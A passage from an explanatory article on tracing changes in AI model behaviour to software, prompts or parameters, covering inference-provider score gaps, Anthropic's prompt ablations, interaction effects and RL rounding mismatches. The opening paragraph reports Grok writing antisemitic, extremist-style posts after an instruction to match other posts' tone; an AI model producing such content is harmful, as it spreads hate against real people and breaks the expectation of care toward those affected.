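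xAI could be right about the trigger even so. The timing fits, and an instruction to match the tone of other posts could make a model much more offensive overnight. But the instruction contained no antisemitic text. Grok had to recognise the tone of extremist posts and write new ones in the same style, and it learned to do that in training.

### Separating the software from the model

Engineers can find which part is responsible for a behaviour by changing one thing at a time. They first keep the parameters and prompt fixed and vary the software, for example by restoring last month's version or running the model on another server. If the behaviour changes, the software contributes to it. They then keep the software fixed and vary the prompt or the parameters, for example by deleting one instruction or loading an earlier model.

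Outsiders can make the first comparison using models with downloadable parameters, because many companies run the same model on their own servers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compares these services with its own installation of the official parameters. On a test of giving commands to other programs, its installation of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some services scored only 22%. Some services running another model, GLM-5.2, cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst of them scored at most half as much as the reference installation on hard science questions. A service may also score low because the company has rounded the parameters to save memory, in which case the parameters aren't strictly the same.

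Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a tool for the same purpose after users reported odd test results. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that wrong settings, such as temperature, caused many of these results. The tool includes maths problems with very long answers because they expose faults that short tests miss.

Anthropic made the second comparison when it removed single lines from its system prompt while keeping the software and the parameters fixed. It also varied the parameters by having Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the same code, which included the change that had made Claude forgetful. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

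Varying only one part can still mislead, because a fault may need two changes together. With invented test scores, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 79 |
| New model | 81 | 60 |

Tests that change only the software or only the model would miss a problem that appears only when the new versions are combined. Anthropic's length limits caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. For Grok, a full comparison would run the same model on the same posts with and without the July update, then run a different model with the update. If the different model's replies were civil, Grok's training would be partly responsible, even if the update had triggered its uncivil posts.

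All these comparisons need many answers per version, because answers vary with load even when nobody has changed anything. In a repeatable mode, a single request can be enough, because if even one token of the answer changes on the same hardware, the software, the prompt or the parameters must have changed.

A software fault during training can affect the model's final parameters. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another recalculates their probabilities to work out how to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are based on slightly wrong numbers. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way. With standard software, its average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its success rate on competition maths problems fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When both programs did exactly the same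 arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843. Moving the damaged model to better software afterwards wouldn't repair it, because the rounding differences had already changed what it learned.
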